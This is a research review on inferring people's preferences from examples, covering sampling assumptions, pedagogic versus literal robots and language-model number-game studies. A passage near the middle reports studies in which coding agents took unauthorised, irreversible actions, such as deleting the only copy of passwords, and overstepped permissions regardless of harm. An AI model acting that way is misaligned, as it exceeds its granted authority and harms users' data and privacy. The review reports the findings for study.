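Milli and Dragan tested the theorem on people using paths from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment, which had 60 participants, some of whom were teaching. Each of the three colours could be safe or dangerous, so there were eight possible reward functions. The robots started with all eight equally likely, observed a path, and then chose the most probable reward function.

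The pedagogic robot assumed that a teacher's reward for each step was

r′ = r + κ × (the increase in a literal robot's belief in the true reward function),

where r is the points for the step and κ (kappa) measures how much the teacher cares about teaching. The settings were those that had best matched people's behaviour in earlier work.

The pedagogic robot was least accurate with people who weren't teaching. It did significantly worse with them than the literal robot did with people who were teaching, as the theorem predicts. Even with teachers, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the result suggests that the pedagogic robot had little or no advantage in the situation it was designed for. It was more accurate than the literal robot when simulated humans followed the teaching model exactly.

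Real teachers must therefore have departed from the teaching model. It was the better fit for only 70.0% of people who were teaching, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people who were just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest acted literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

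They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two strategies from step to step. An even mixture fitted the teachers best as a group, although many individuals strongly favored one strategy. Even a mixture with just 1% of the other strategy fitted far better than either pure model, probably because a pure model assigns almost no probability to some of the steps people took.

This explains only part of the result. Even at 90%, the simulated pedagogic robot was more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways. Milli and Dragan didn't identify these departures but consider them the best reason to prefer a literal robot. The evidence comes from one type of task and one model of teaching, so a better model might still help.

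### Can a better model of people lead to worse guesses?

Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot the mixed model, which predicted the teachers' steps much better, but the robot's guesses about the reward function didn't improve. They then constructed a small example in which a model that predicts behaviour better leads to worse guesses.

To retell the example with dinners, suppose a vegetarian shows tofu twice and dal once, while someone who eats anything shows dal twice and lamb four times. Model A matches these proportions exactly. Model B does too for the vegetarian, but wrongly assumes that the other person shows dal two-thirds of the time and lamb one-third. The nine dinners are four times as probable under Model A as under Model B.

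Suppose a learner starts by considering the two kinds of person equally likely. Tofu and lamb identify the person under either model, so only the three dal dinners matter. Model A leaves the learner at 50% for each of them. Model B makes it 67% sure that the person eats anything, which is true for two of the three. Multiplying together the probabilities that the learner gives to the right answers yields 1/8 for Model A and 4/27 for Model B, so Model B leads to better guesses. (The paper prints the second figure as 8/81, which would reverse the conclusion, but its own data give 4/27.)

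Model B scores higher because its mistake offsets the learner's bad prior. Six of the nine dinners came from the person who eats anything, but the learner started at 50%. If it had started at two-thirds, Model A would have scored 4/27 (about 0.148) and Model B 16/125 (0.128). The example is therefore more a warning about combining a good model of behaviour with a bad prior than about good models in general. A model could still predict better for reasons that don't help with inference, for instance by capturing how long people pause between steps.

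Other theoretical work gives some support to both sides. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) finds that an arbitrarily small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. But under certain assumptions, including one about the mathematical shape of the human's behaviour, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error, so improving the model lowers the maximum reward error.

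*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a 2023 analysis by Skalse and Abate, which found that a learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no robustness to errors in that assumption, while one that uses the Boltzmann model is robust to quite a range of errors.

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate models of teachers. A simple robot might be better overall if people can predict what it will learn from them.

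### The case for expecting teaching

Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) argued in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* that robots need rich mathematical models of human cognition to learn what people want. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) identified a class of problems in which a robot that expects the human to be teaching it can work out the human's goal from a single action. They call such a robot pragmatic, and it corresponds to Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot.

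Their example is a game in which a human and a robot build a shape together. Two blocks are in place. The human adds one more, and then the robot adds the last. A wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a 20% chance.

A person building alone would have to start at the side to make the wide shape, but could start in either place to make the tall one. So if the human puts her block at the side, a literal robot doubles the odds of the wide shape, which raises its probability to 33%. This is the size principle applied to one example, with the number of good first moves as the size. The probability can't exceed 33% even if the robot assumes that the human never makes mistakes.

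At 33%, the robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and spoils the wide shape. If the human starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape. She can't get the wide shape whatever she does. Lazarski and Fisac call the robot incorrigible because the human can't correct its mistaken belief in time. The same thing happens whenever the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability below one-third.

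A pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted the tall shape would have placed her first block on top, since that would leave no doubt about her goal. If she places it at the side, the robot takes this as evidence that she wants the wide shape. Its confidence approaches 100% if it assumes that she is almost perfectly rational.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible strategy in what they call action-separable games. In these games, a teaching human would use different actions for different goals, and signalling the goal doesn't worsen performance on the task. The time needed to find the strategy is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions, which is much faster than solving such games in general.

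They also respond to the worry that pragmatic robots are too sensitive to wrong assumptions. In their view, such a robot gives the human more control whether or not its model of her is accurate. That is true in the block game, where only the pragmatic robot lets her build either shape. But she has to know which move signals which shape. With the same starting belief of 20%, the robots complete the right shape this often:

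| Robot | Human who signals | Human who just builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 100% | 60% |
| Literal | 80% | 80% |

These numbers match Milli and Dragan's ranking. The pragmatic robot fails when a person who wants the tall shape happens to start at the side without trying to signal anything. It does better on average only if more than half of people signal.

The advantage also depends on how reliable the robot assumes the human to be. With a rationality parameter of 5, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape from 20% to 71%. With a parameter of 1, that belief rises only to 31%, and the robot still builds the tall shape. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method in this small game without human participants, so their results show how much a robot could gain by expecting the right kind of teaching but don't address Milli and Dragan's finding that real teachers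 differ from the model.

### Does the ranking apply to weak and strong sampling?

Milli and Dragan's argument for the less ambitious assumption would favour weak sampling over strong only if the middle line of their proof carries over. In this version, a weak-sampling learner replaces the literal robot and a strong-sampling learner replaces the pedagogic one. The two lines about best responses still hold, because each learner has the right likelihood for its own kind of data. The middle line would require the weak-sampling learner to do at least as well with dishes the woman picks from those she wants as with random dishes that she labels.

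This fails because a weak-sampling learner needs refusals to rule out broader hypotheses, and the dishes she picks include none.

The meal example shows how much difference this makes. As before, "vegetarian Indian" covers 10 of 100 dishes, "vegetarian" covers 40 and "anything" covers all 100, with prior probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. Each learner sees three dishes and guesses the most probable hypothesis. The strong-sampling learner applies the size principle to every dish the person wants and uses refusals only to rule out hypotheses.

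If the three dishes are random and she labels them, the weak-sampling learner's accuracy depends on which hypothesis is true:

- If she wants only vegetarian Indian food, the learner is right when at least one dish is vegetarian but not Indian, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.
- If she is a vegetarian, the learner is right when at least one dish isn't vegetarian, which has a probability of 1 − 0.4³, or 94%.
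- If she eats anything, the learner is always right.

Weighting these by the priors gives 91%. If she instead picks three dishes she wants, the weak-sampling learner always guesses "anything", so it is right only 50% of the time.

The table also includes a case where she labels dishes from a pool that is 90% vegetarian Indian. The other 10% contains two non-vegetarian dishes for each non-Indian vegetarian dish, as in the full list.

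| Where the dishes come from | Learner's assumption | Right | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dishes, labelled | Weak | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Random dishes, labelled | Strong | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| Picked from what she wants | Weak | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Picked from what she wants | Strong | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Mostly vegetarian Indian pool, labelled | Weak | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| Mostly vegetarian Indian pool, labelled | Strong | 32% | Under 0.1% | 68% |

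With random dishes, the ranking is reversed. Wrongly assuming weak sampling when she picked the dishes gives 50% accuracy, while wrongly assuming strong sampling when she only labelled them gives 89%. With the lopsided pool, the second figure falls to 32%, so wrongly assuming strong sampling becomes the less accurate of the two. But the middle line of the proof still fails with this pool, because the weak-sampling learner is more accurate with dishes she labelled (58%) than with dishes she picked (50%).

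A designer who is unsure where the dishes came from can weight these scores by how likely each source is. If the alternative is random labelled dishes, assuming strong sampling gives the higher expected accuracy when there is more than about a 5% chance that the person picked the dishes from those she wants. If the alternative is the lopsided pool, that chance has to be above about 35%.

Collecting more dishes fixes some of these errors. After ten random labelled dishes, both learners are right 99% of the time. With ten dishes from the lopsided pool, the weak-sampling learner reaches 71% and the strong-sampling one 54%. But a weak-sampling learner given only dishes she picked stays at 50%, no matter how many it gets. That figure is the prior probability of "anything", so it would change with other priors.

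If the woman understood how a weak-sampling learner worked, she could always teach it what she wants with one well-chosen labelled dish. If she refused risotto, it would infer that she wants only vegetarian Indian food. If she refused lamb, it would guess "vegetarian", and if she accepted any dish, it would guess "anything". Milli and Dragan's ranking does cover this kind of teaching, because she chooses the dish to suit the actual learner instead of picking at random from what she wants.

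### When one mistake does more harm

The scores above count every wrong guess equally, but one kind of mistake may be worse than the other. For labelled dishes, the weak-sampling learner makes fewer mistakes, but all its wrong guesses are too broad. If a guess that is too broad does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as one that is too narrow, the strong-sampling learner does less total harm, both with random dishes and with the lopsided pool. If serving meat to a vegetarian is much worse than denying someone a curry, strong sampling can be the safer assumption even when it is false.

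But a learner can weigh the harm of each mistake instead of just acting on its best guess. If an unwanted dish does harm L and a missed dish does harm M, it should order a dish only when the chance that she wants it is above L/(L + M). If an unwanted dish is 20 times as bad as a missed one, that threshold is about 95%. After the three vegetarian Indian dinners, a weak-sampling assistant that averages over hypotheses gives lamb a 50% chance and risotto an 80% chance, so it orders neither. It avoids serving meat to a vegetarian, but it won't order anything outside vegetarian Indian food until it gets more evidence, such as an answer from her.

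This kind of caution doesn't protect an overconfident learner. A strong-sampling assistant gives the risotto a 2.5% chance of being wanted. Even if missing a wanted dish were 20 times as bad as ordering an unwanted one, the threshold for ordering would be 4.8%, and the assistant still wouldn't order the risotto. If the three dinners came from a takeaway that sells little else, no reasonable weighing of harms would correct the mistake. The woman may not notice it either, since she would complain about an unwanted lamb curry but not about a risotto that was never suggested.

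Complaints come too late when an action is irreversible. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which are programs that write code and manage files for a user. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and an old settings file containing the only copy of some passwords. Three of the four agents shown in the example deleted the passwords.

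Qu and colleagues also compared requests that stated what the agent was allowed to do with otherwise identical requests that didn't. For one agent, Claude Code, removing the explicit limits raised the share of runs with unauthorised actions from 0% to 17.1%. This shows that inferring too broad a permission from limited evidence, a mistake that weak sampling makes more likely, can lead to unauthorised actions. However, the experiment doesn't test a sampling assumption, because the agents weren't learning from examples.

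An agent that weighed harms properly would be more careful when overstepping could do damage. In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* with 91 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair, the unauthorised action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy, and in the other it wouldn't. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of the harmful cases and 20.8% of the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The agents seem to have taken little account of how much harm a mistake would do.

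Asking the person can avoid both mistakes, but it also has a drawback. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which language models build structures from spoken-style instructions that sometimes leave out a colour or number. One speaker, Pia, leaves out a detail only when it matches the previous structure. The other, Lisa, leaves out details that match in only 4 of 12 cases. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5.

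A builder that always asks about missing details earns 60 points from 12 incomplete instructions with either speaker. One that always assumes a match earns 120 with Pia but loses 40 with Lisa. Treating Lisa like Pia therefore lowers the score by 100 points, while treating Pia like Lisa lowers it by 60. The three models that Bila and colleagues tested, all released in 2025, hardly adjusted their questions to the speaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked each speaker about 12 questions, while GPT-5.1 asked almost none.

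In Zhang and colleagues' wider set of tasks, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The agents chose when to ask, so asking may not have caused the whole difference.

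## Do language models treat examples as strongly sampled?

People now often tell a language model what they want by giving it a few examples. A woman might type that she liked the chana masala, the palak paneer and the dal makhani, and ask for another suggestion. A reward model's training rule fixes a likelihood, but nobody has specified for the language model how probable her three examples are under each hypothesis about her tastes. Any consistent sampling assumption the model has came from training, and researchers can only discover it by testing the model.

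Personalisation systems can also omit how the examples were chosen. *POPI* (2025), a method for summarising a user's preferences in words, gives a language model pairs of preferred and rejected answers and asks it to work out what the user likes. The instruction describes the pairs but not how they were selected.

On such tasks, models infer some preferences too narrowly and others too broadly. In *CUPID* (2025), models inferred users' preferences from earlier conversations. Even when they saw only the relevant conversations, less than 70% of what they inferred was correct, partly because they added irrelevant details. Some of their worst answers were too broad or vague. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that models followed a stated preference better than an unstated one that shared the same underlying reason. These errors could have many causes besides a sampling assumption,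 so the clearest evidence comes from simpler tasks.

### Numbers and cities

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested five models on the number game, using 146 sets of one to four numbers, and compared the models with people who had played it. They also made a version with 500 cities and 18 categories, such as capitals and African cities, but had no human answers for it.

For each set of examples, they checked which of the categories that fit the examples best matched the pattern of yes answers. If a learner is sensitive to suspicious coincidences, its answers should match the smallest of these categories more closely as it sees more examples. People's answers showed this pattern, though less strongly than those of a Bayesian model with the size principle.

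The models answered under three prompts. The first gave the examples and asked the question. The second began with two worked answers that named a property, such as "divisible by 3". The third listed the properties of every number, for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of 2. The table shows how often each model answered yes in the number game. People answered yes 24% of the time, and the Bayesian model 12%.

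| Model | Question only | Worked answers first | Properties listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 59% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 78% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 38% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 11% | 25% |

Given only the question, the models mostly did no better than random answers at matching the smallest category. GPT-4o improved slightly once it had three or four examples. Llama-3-8B erred by accepting nearly everything, and GPT-3.5 by accepting almost nothing. A single model's acceptance rate could also vary by subject. GPT-4o accepted 34% of the numbers but 85% of the cities.

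GPT-4o scored 0.98 out of 1 when Padmanabhan and colleagues asked it directly whether numbers were even, prime and so on, so ignorance of the categories doesn't explain why it showed little preference for the smallest one until the prompt mentioned such properties. Both the worked answers and the list of properties strengthened that preference, and with the list its answers came close to people's. The other models were less consistent. Llama-3-8B's share of yes answers fell to 23%, almost the same as people's, but its answers followed the smallest category less clearly for numbers than for cities, so it didn't necessarily accept the same numbers as people did.

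Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that language models can show the coincidence effect if they have access to the relevant hypotheses. That's plausible, but the list of properties also gave the models the categories the researchers used for scoring. The list may have changed which hypotheses the models considered without changing how they weighed the examples.

### Narrow answers without the size principle

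A learner that assumes weak sampling can still come to give answers that match the smallest category. Suppose it gives equal prior probability to each of the 33 number categories in the study, and answers yes when a number has at least a 50% chance of being accepted.

The learner first sees 66, which fits five categories: even numbers, numbers ending in 6, and multiples of 3, 6 and 11. It accepts exactly the multiples of 6, because only they belong to at least three of the five. These answers hardly match the smallest category, the multiples of 11. The learner then sees 78, which leaves only the even numbers and the multiples of 3 and 6. It still accepts exactly the multiples of 6, but these are now the smallest category. On the overlap score that Padmanabhan and colleagues used, where 1 is a perfect match, its agreement with the smallest category has risen from 0.08 to 1 even though its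 answers are the same.

So a better match with the smallest category isn't enough to establish strong sampling, in models or in people. Navarro and colleagues' method avoids this problem by checking whether answers become narrower when the new examples rule nothing out.

This helps explain an apparent conflict with Bazigaran and Sohn, who analysed the same human data. Padmanabhan and colleagues measured how narrow people's answers were, while Bazigaran and Sohn tested whether the size principle was needed to predict those answers. Their Bayesian model fitted the answers almost as well without the size principle (a divergence of 0.33) as with it (0.30, with its settings fitted to those answers). People's answers can favour the smallest category even if the size principle contributes little.

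For o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, the size principle seemed to matter much more. Removing it raised the divergence from 0.49 to 0.65. But the version that best matched o1-mini, at 0.42, had no prior and chose the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. That version was the worst match for people, at 0.66.

Given one example and no prior, the size principle favors the hypothesis that nothing else qualifies. If the example is 43, "only 43" has the highest likelihood because it contains a single number. In line with this, o1-mini rarely accepted any other number after one example, whereas people accepted some nearby numbers and some that fit a rule the example also fit. After seeing both 15 and 70, o1-mini found a rule that covered them. An assistant like this would conclude from one dal that the woman wants only dal, then broaden its guess when she added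 palak paneer.

Bazigaran and Sohn attribute this to a maximum-likelihood strategy. But a language model that didn't infer a rule from one example would give the same answers, without any assumption about where the example came from. The good fit of a size-based model is therefore weak evidence that o1-mini treats examples as strongly sampled.

The two studies' findings about language models are also compatible, because they mostly concern different models and roughly agree where they overlap. Asking GPT-4o to follow worked answers cut its acceptances from 34% to 11%, which suggests that reasoning before answering can make a model more cautious. Bazigaran and Sohn also tried Llama-3-8B, which often accepted nearly every number, whereas DeepSeek-V3 mostly accepted only the examples, so no single sampling assumption describes all these models.

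### What would a human-like answer be?

Two studies from 2026 give further reasons to doubt that people apply the size principle at full strength in the number game. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write and test psychological theories. For the number game, the agents started from three Bayesian models in the tradition of Tenenbaum's and drew on a collection of 272,700 human answers. Their best theory outperformed all three models at predicting answers the agents hadn't seen.

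Under the theory, each example counted as weaker evidence than it would for an ideal Bayesian. This fits the low values of θ that Navarro and colleagues found in many of their students. The theory also changed the prior, for example by giving more weight to "numbers above 50", so the weaker weighting of examples accounts for only part of the improvement.

In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) trained a neural network to imitate Tenenbaum's Bayesian model, using 100,000 invented rounds of the game, and then trained it further on human answers to 178 sets of numbers. On 51 new sets, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's answers, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model.

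The examples 66 and 78 show what the Bayesian model was missing. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and 16 multiples of 6, so two strongly sampled examples favour "multiples of 6" over "even numbers" by a factor of about 10. The Bayesian model gave "multiples of 6" a probability of 53% and "even numbers" 5%. But people mostly overlooked the multiples of 6 or found them less convincing, and the best description of the trained network's answers gave "even numbers" 46%. Similarly, after 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model gave "multiples of 8" a probability of 89%, while people also accepted other even numbers, numbers ending in 8, and all the numbers in the eighties.

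Lake and colleagues tested whether people think of even numbers more readily, which would be a matter of the prior. They refitted the prior probability of all 5,084 hypotheses to human answers, but the correlation rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. When they let the likelihoods vary freely as well, it reached 0.78. This suggests that the likelihood is a larger problem than the prior, though the size principle is not necessarily at fault. A free likelihood can also allow for exceptions, so that "numbers ending in 6" remains possible after an example such as 78.

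These results all come from one collection of human answers, so they don't independently confirm each other. The players also believed a computer program had produced the numbers. They might draw narrower conclusions from examples a person had picked to express a taste. Still, a designer who wants a language model to generalise as people do shouldn't assume an ideal strong-sampling learner is the right target. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' comparison, that learner accepted half as many numbers as people did.

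### Newer models

Padmanabhan and colleagues, and Bazigaran and Sohn, tested models from 2024 or earlier, which are much less capable than those of late 2026. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 models, some released in 2026, on 258 psychology experiments, including the number game.

In one question, people and models judged whether a program that had produced 15, 39 and 35 was likely to produce 41. Only two of the eleven people who answered (18%) said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in all ten of their runs, on the grounds that every number so far was odd.

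There are 50 odd numbers up to 100 but only 25 numbers from 15 to 39, so three strongly sampled examples favour that range over "odd numbers" by a factor of 8, before accounting for the prior. The models gave a broader answer than this would suggest, but the range may not have been among their hypotheses. Their explanations mention only the rule, and Bazigaran and Sohn had likewise found that o1-mini relied on mathematical rules where people also used closeness. If the range was missing, the models' answers are weak evidence about whether they assume strong sampling.

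Wu and colleagues chose the question because models and people clearly disagreed on it, and they describe such cases as "illustrative rather than representative". Across all the text experiments, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, compared with an estimated 93% for another group of people. These figures cover topics from moral judgement to physical reasoning, so they don't show how well the models handle examples.

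Some newer models can work with an explicit likelihood. In work by Prystawski and colleagues, agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 improved on the number-game theories by rewriting Bayesian models as code. But a model that can program the size principle when asked to build a theory may not use it when a woman mentions three dinners.

### Choosing examples for a language model

If a language model expected examples to be helpful, people might get better results by choosing them carefully. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether careful choice makes a difference in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They studied how well models could convey criteria for judging text, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise.

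A model first received a message containing a criterion's name and definition, and sometimes examples, and used it to label a set of texts. Next, it saw 30 of the labelled texts without the message and had to write a rule that would produce those labels, which it then applied to new texts. The score measured, in bits, how much information the rule's labels gave about the labels based on the original message.

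Examples added very little. With the definition alone, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.036 bits and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.043, averaged over 449 criteria. Adding four random texts, two the model had labelled yes and two it had labelled no, raised these scores by 0.005 and 0.007. For some smaller models, examples slightly lowered the score.

Spangher and colleagues then tried choosing the examples in several other ways. They showed pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels, as a good teacher might show two curries that differ only in whether they contain meat. This improved on the definition alone by just 0.004 bits. They also searched for the six texts that worked best when the model had to recover the criterion. In the most favourable version, Llama-70B ran this search for itself on 48 criteria. Its chosen texts beat arbitrary ones by 0.014 bits on the criteria hardest to convey and by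 0.026 on the others, but both differences could easily be chance. None of the methods clearly beat arbitrary examples with the same kind of label, although Llama-70B's search may still have a moderate benefit.

The larger models did use the examples. When Spangher and colleagues swapped the "satisfies" and "does not satisfy" headings on examples that the models had written, the scores of Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-70B fell by 0.012 and 0.014 bits. Real examples also reduced a more basic problem, answering no for every new text. Llama-70B did this on 121 of the 449 criteria when it had only a definition, and on 92 when it also had four labelled texts. These examples may have helped partly by showing that some texts deserved a yes.

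These results don't show whether the models assumed weak, strong or pedagogical sampling. Every message contained a definition, the examples usually included both kinds of label, and the models weren't told who had picked the examples. A learner that assumed weak sampling should still have benefited from pairs close to the boundary, because those rule out the most hypotheses. The models gained so little that they probably learned little from the examples beyond what was already in the definition. They were also fairly small, at 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 might do better.

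*Beyond Skepticism* (2026) proposes a test that varies why a model receives information. A model translates a text, and then a teacher either corrects the translation on purpose or accidentally reveals their own version. If the model revises its translation differently in the two cases, it is distinguishing teaching from accident, as the children with the toy did. But the test measures how much a model relies on advice, so it doesn't show how far a model extends a category.

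None of these studies gives a language model the same category examples with different accounts of who chose them, as Xu and Tenenbaum did with children and adults. An easy test would be to tell a model either that the woman picked her three vegetarian Indian dinners from everything she likes, or that somebody served her those three and she said yes to each. A model that took account of sampling would be less willing to suggest the risotto in the first case, and the difference between the two cases should grow as more vegetarian Indian dinners were listed.

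## Can a learner work out how the examples were chosen?

If nobody has told the assistant how the woman came to show it three vegetarian Indian dinners, it can treat the sampling process as a second unknown and infer it together with her tastes. Let s be the process, which here is either strong or weak sampling. Bayes' rule then applies to every pairing of a hypothesis with a process:

P(h, s | X) ∝ P(X | h, s) P(h) P(s)

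The assistant gets its beliefs about her tastes by adding up the probabilities of the pairs that share a hypothesis, and its beliefs about how the dinners came about by adding up the probabilities of those that share a process. Gweon and colleagues used the same method to model infants' inferences about squeaky balls.

### The three dinners again

Suppose the assistant starts with even odds on strong and weak sampling. The hypotheses are still "vegetarian Indian" (10 dishes, prior 20%), "vegetarian" (40 dishes, 30%) and "anything" (100 dishes, 50%). Averaged over these hypotheses, the three dinners have a probability of about 1 in 4,900 under strong sampling. If a weakly sampled dish is equally likely to be any of the 100, their probability under weak sampling is 1 in a million. After seeing the dinners, the assistant's odds are therefore about 205 to 1 in favour of strong sampling.

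If weakly sampled dishes instead come from the earlier lopsided pool, which is 90% vegetarian Indian, each of the ten vegetarian Indian dishes has a 9% chance of being drawn. The probability of the three dinners under weak sampling then rises to 0.09³, or 1 in 1,372, and the dinners now favour weak sampling by about 3.6 to 1.

| Where weakly sampled dishes come from | Chance sampling was strong | Chance of "vegetarian Indian" | Chance she wants risotto |
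|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from all 100 dishes | 99.5% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% vegetarian Indian | 22% | 37% | 63% |
| Either of these, equally likely | 36% | 48% | 52% |
| Only vegetarian Indian | 17% | 33% | 67% |

The dinners and the priors are the same in every row, so only the pool changes the result. Three vegetarian Indian dinners are good evidence that she picked them, but only if they would rarely have turned up otherwise. It doesn't help much if the assistant is unsure about the pool. In the third row, it gives the two pools equal weight, but the dinners are 729 times as likely to come from the lopsided pool as from the even one, so the lopsided pool largely determines the result.

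### Why more dinners may not settle it

Suppose the woman keeps showing vegetarian Indian dinners. If the pool contains only vegetarian Indian dishes, each has a one in ten chance of turning up. The chance is the same if she wants only vegetarian Indian food and picks at random from what she likes. Any run of dinners is as likely under one explanation as under the other, so no number of dinners can show which is right, and the risotto's chance stays at 67%.

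If the assistant knows that the pool is 90% vegetarian Indian, more dinners help, but slowly, because each one favours the picky woman over weak sampling by a factor of only 1.11. The risotto's chance falls to 51% after ten dinners and 14% after thirty. But this inference depends on the other 10% of dishes being available. If the takeaway had dropped those dishes without the assistant knowing, all thirty dinners would have been certain to be vegetarian Indian, and the assistant would still draw the same conclusion from them.

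A refusal would help, because strong sampling never produces a dish she doesn't want. A change of surroundings would help too. Suppose the woman moves to a street with every kind of kitchen, where weak sampling would draw evenly from all 100 dishes, and her next three dinners are also vegetarian Indian. Combined with the three from the lopsided pool, these dinners lower the risotto's chance from 63% to 0.3%, because her dinners stayed the same when the pool changed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a related 2022 proof that if a learner sees an expert act in environments that differ enough in how actions lead to results, the rewards it infers can carry over to new environments even if it can't determine them exactly.

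### One process for the whole set, or one for each dish

Joint inference assumes that all three dinners came from the same process. Navarro and colleagues' θ mixture lets each dinner be strongly or weakly sampled independently of the others. They justify it partly by conservatism, the finding that people revise their beliefs more slowly than Bayes' rule implies. Slower revision makes sense if real observations are often correlated or corrupted.

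The table shows the risotto's chance under each mixture, with θ = 0.5 for the dish-by-dish version and even odds for the whole-set version.

| Where weakly sampled dishes come from | Mixture | 3 dinners | 10 dinners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from all 100 dishes | Dish by dish | 6% | under 0.01% |
| Evenly from all 100 dishes | Whole set | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 90% vegetarian Indian | Dish by dish | 41% | 1.4% |
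| 90% vegetarian Indian | Whole set | 63% | 51% |

With the lopsided pool, the two learners reach very different conclusions. A dish-by-dish learner assigns only a 1 in 1,024 chance that none of the ten dinners was a real pick, so it is confident that some of them reflect her tastes. A whole-set learner starts with a 50% chance that none was, and the dinners barely change that estimate.

### Can behaviour reveal both the wants and the process?

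In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general result. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. A sampling process is the part of the planner that determines which examples she shows.

They assume that the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to observe. Even then, any reward function fits if the planner is strange enough. For the woman's dinners, three of the possible explanations are:

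- She has no preferences and would eat these dinners whatever she wanted.
- She values exactly what she does, and always does what she values most.
- She hates exactly what she does, and always does what she hates most.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't favour the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. All three explanations need a program only a little longer than one that describes the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of a person's wants and biases needs a longer one. Reversing both the wants and the planner in the realistic account adds very little length. A learner that acts on a reward function that fits the behaviour therefore can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst case.

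They conclude that the learner needs some assumptions about people that it can't get from observing them. The dinner assistant already makes several, because it considers only two processes and three hypotheses, and ignores the possibility that she hates what she eats. These assumptions make its problem much easier than the general one. But "she eats anything and the takeaway sells only one kind of food" has the same form as the first explanation in the list, since her dinners would be the same whatever she wanted.

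### Learning how people behave instead of assuming it

Extra information can come from cases in which what the person wanted is known. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate a demonstrator's planning, then worked backwards through it to infer the reward. They assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. They also needed either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

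They tested this on simulated demonstrators in small grids. One planned perfectly, and five had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Six more planned in the same ways but chose actions with some randomness. The learner saw 8,000 of a demonstrator's policies, each for a different grid. In the known-rewards version, 7,000 of these came with their rewards. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a planner earned by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over each group of six.

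| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Without randomness | With randomness | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assumed noisily rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Assumed optimal, with exact planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

When all four used the same kind of network, both learned models did better on average than either fixed assumption. But the network only approximated planning, and this lost some of the reward. For the perfect demonstrator, exact planning recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the model learned from known rewards. Rohin Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their averages suggest a narrower conclusion, because exact planning had the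 advantage only when the demonstrators acted without randomness. A learner that started from an untrained network and had no known rewards recovered under 3% of the reward, so learning required either known rewards or a network trained beforehand.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the model of the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using past behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. On the same grids, the method came close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator. They also tried it on a simulated robot arm, using demonstrations in which the arm only gestured towards the place where an object should go and never picked the object up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gestures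 made no progress.

Suppose earlier customers showed an assistant a few dinners and then labelled the whole menu. The assistant could learn about sampling by counting how many of those who showed three vegetarian Indian dinners also liked risotto. The count would reflect how takeaways, habits and attempts to teach affected which dinners customers showed, so nobody would have to write down a likelihood.

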